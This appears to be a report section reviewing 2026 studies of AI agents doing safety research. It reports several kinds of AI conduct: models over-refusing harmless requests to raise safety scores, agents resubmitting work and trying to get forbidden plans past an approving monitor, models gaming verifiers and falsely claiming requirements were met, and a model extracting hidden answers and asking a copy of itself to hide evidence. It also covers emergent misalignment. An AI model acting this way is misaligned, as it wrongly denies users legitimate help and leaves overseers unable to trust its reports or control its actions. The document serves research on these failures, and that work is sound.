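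Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark all raised their score on it, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on the benchmarks they had not seen. Many methods also made the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for this reason closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6 per cent. In the most extreme case, the trained model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

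The loophole appeared again when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a larger model. The best version that passed every check had a combined safety score of 21.6. A rejected version scored 48.0 but was more likely to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected, 69 refused too much. The researchers had expected this and added a check against it. People asking for a design for a more capable system would have to anticipate loopholes they have never seen an AI use.

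Even good benchmarks may become less informative near the top of their range. For two faults, the researchers took methods from different points in the agents' ranking and tested them in conversations with the auditing AI, which rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
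| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle made the models much safer, but moving from the middle to the top made little difference. The agents may have begun to improve the scores without improving the behaviour, an example of Goodhart's law. Or the small models might already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. The researchers had four methods for each fault, too few to tell which explanation was right.

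### Cheating by the research agents

The researchers checked the records of all 1,601 methods, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, for signs of cheating. They found it in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its ranking, and the researchers reported none of them as a success.

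One agent noticed that the examples it wanted to use did exactly what the sycophancy test did. It reasoned that it could present them as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The three explanations can overlap, since this agent had the skill to do the work, was pursuing a proxy, and planned to mislead its reviewer. But its purpose was to get a better score, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that it wanted the model to be unsafe.

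The hidden benchmarks and the agents' written reasoning make this study better than most at distinguishing the explanations, but it would still miss an intention that an agent never wrote down. The monitor that approved proposals and the AI that confirmed the cheating were also versions of Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share the agents' blind spots. The researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

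### Using one model to align a slightly stronger one

The researchers also tried something close to a single step of staged bootstrapping. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early model to 65 per cent on the combined safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

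That is an impressive result for a small amount of data and less than three days of work. But the two models were nearly equal in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the early model had already received some training relevant to alignment. The score covers only the ten known faults, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Staged plans depend on the improvement lasting, since developers would continue to train each new generation to do more.

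### Research without a score to raise

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of task. Agents worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to GPUs to find an answer and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

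One of the questions bears directly on safety because it concerns a language model's persona, the fairly stable habits of behaviour that affect how likely the model is to cheat in training or take unauthorised actions. The agent had to find out whether people could break a persona down into separate traits, and measure and control them by changing the model's parameters. For the other question, the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data became much less accurate on new data.

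The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time. People intervened to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final draft. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the persona paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores were clear rejections.

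David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper and called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without a good reason, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The training data was also small and poorly justified, which Africa thought largely explained why the agent could not produce the harmful behaviour it meant to study.

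Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the alarm paper. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen described this as "proof by example". The alarm the agent recommended instead was close to methods other researchers had already published. It scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Nguyen praised the paper's honest account of its limitations.

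The agents could see reviews of their drafts by other AIs, including one that used the conference's criteria. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research, as they needed to. They also stopped exploring alternatives too early. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

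A lack of skill, particularly judgement, best explains these failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them, which an agent trying only to impress reviewers would have less reason to do. In five cases, an assistant agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught the error each time. However, some of the collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents had to submit a paper of some kind, and a modest negative claim is easy to defend.

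This failure would be dangerous in a safety case, where a negative result is often the reassuring one. The persona agent trained models on harmless changes of tone and reported that they did not start to behave harmfully. Its own AI reviewer called this result "close to definitional". If a company asked an agent whether a training method made its models deceptive, a weak experiment that found no deception would count in favour of the method.

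Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core research team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team released the reviews in full so that others could check the judgements in them. It also repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a real data set, but its experiments were also too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new.

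Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, so the contrast with the ten faults is informative. It could make up for poor judgement by trying again when it got a score within an hour or so showing whether an attempt had worked. But it gave up on good ideas after weak tests if it had to decide for itself what evidence would answer the question. Designing a safe successor involves both kinds of work, and nobody has a benchmark for the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet.

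### Reward hacking in other work

Recent experiments outside safety research show that training a model on an easily exploited score can raise the score while making the model's answers worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model against an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. During training, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Acceptance rose and accuracy fell in all five runs.

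The model could answer correctly far more often before the training, so lack of skill cannot explain the drop. The training rewarded whatever the checker accepted, which can explain the drop without any intent to mislead.

A proxy can also reward a model for praising its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained to answer science questions, with an AI judge grading its answers against a list of requirements. The model increasingly wrote that it had met the requirements without supplying the required content. Late in training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers and gave no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A reviewer of safety designs could similarly give credit to a section that merely asserts, point by point, that the design is safe.

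The same paper shows that training does not always lead to this. A second model first learned from a teacher model's feedback on its answers, then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. The search flagged only 1.7 per cent of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Developers may therefore be able to reduce reward hacking by changing how they train a model before reinforcement learning, even if they keep the same judge.

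Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an AI can do, which people need to know before deciding how much research to give it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

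| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. An attempt in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have completed the task honestly. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress.

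OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to conceal its misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. These incidents are better evidence of intent to mislead than a high score would be. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had a right to review METR's report before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

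Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents spent days working together to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating.

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this effect, a form of "emergent misalignment". If it is common, exploiting a flawed measure of safety could lead an AI to develop worse motives, including an intention to mislead.

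*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests one possible way to prevent this. If a model believes cheating in training is acceptable, learning to cheat might not change how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then gave the models 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models could pass by writing the expected outputs directly into the program or by making the program exit before any test ran. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The belief they taught seems to have been too shallow to affect what the models learned from cheating.

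*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether a model is pursuing a proxy. It uses artificial documents to change what the model believes its grader rewards and what it believes its developer wants. A model that follows the grader when the two differ is seeking reward rather than trying to do what the developer intended. Models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring followed the grader more than the original models did. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have given them a broader tendency to satisfy whoever grades them.

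Developers could repeat this test during training, and a sudden increase would warn them that their scoring rewards something the model recognises as unintended. The test would be less useful for detecting an intention to mislead, because a model that satisfied its grader only to gain trust, and planned to behave differently later, could give the same result as one that just wanted a high score.
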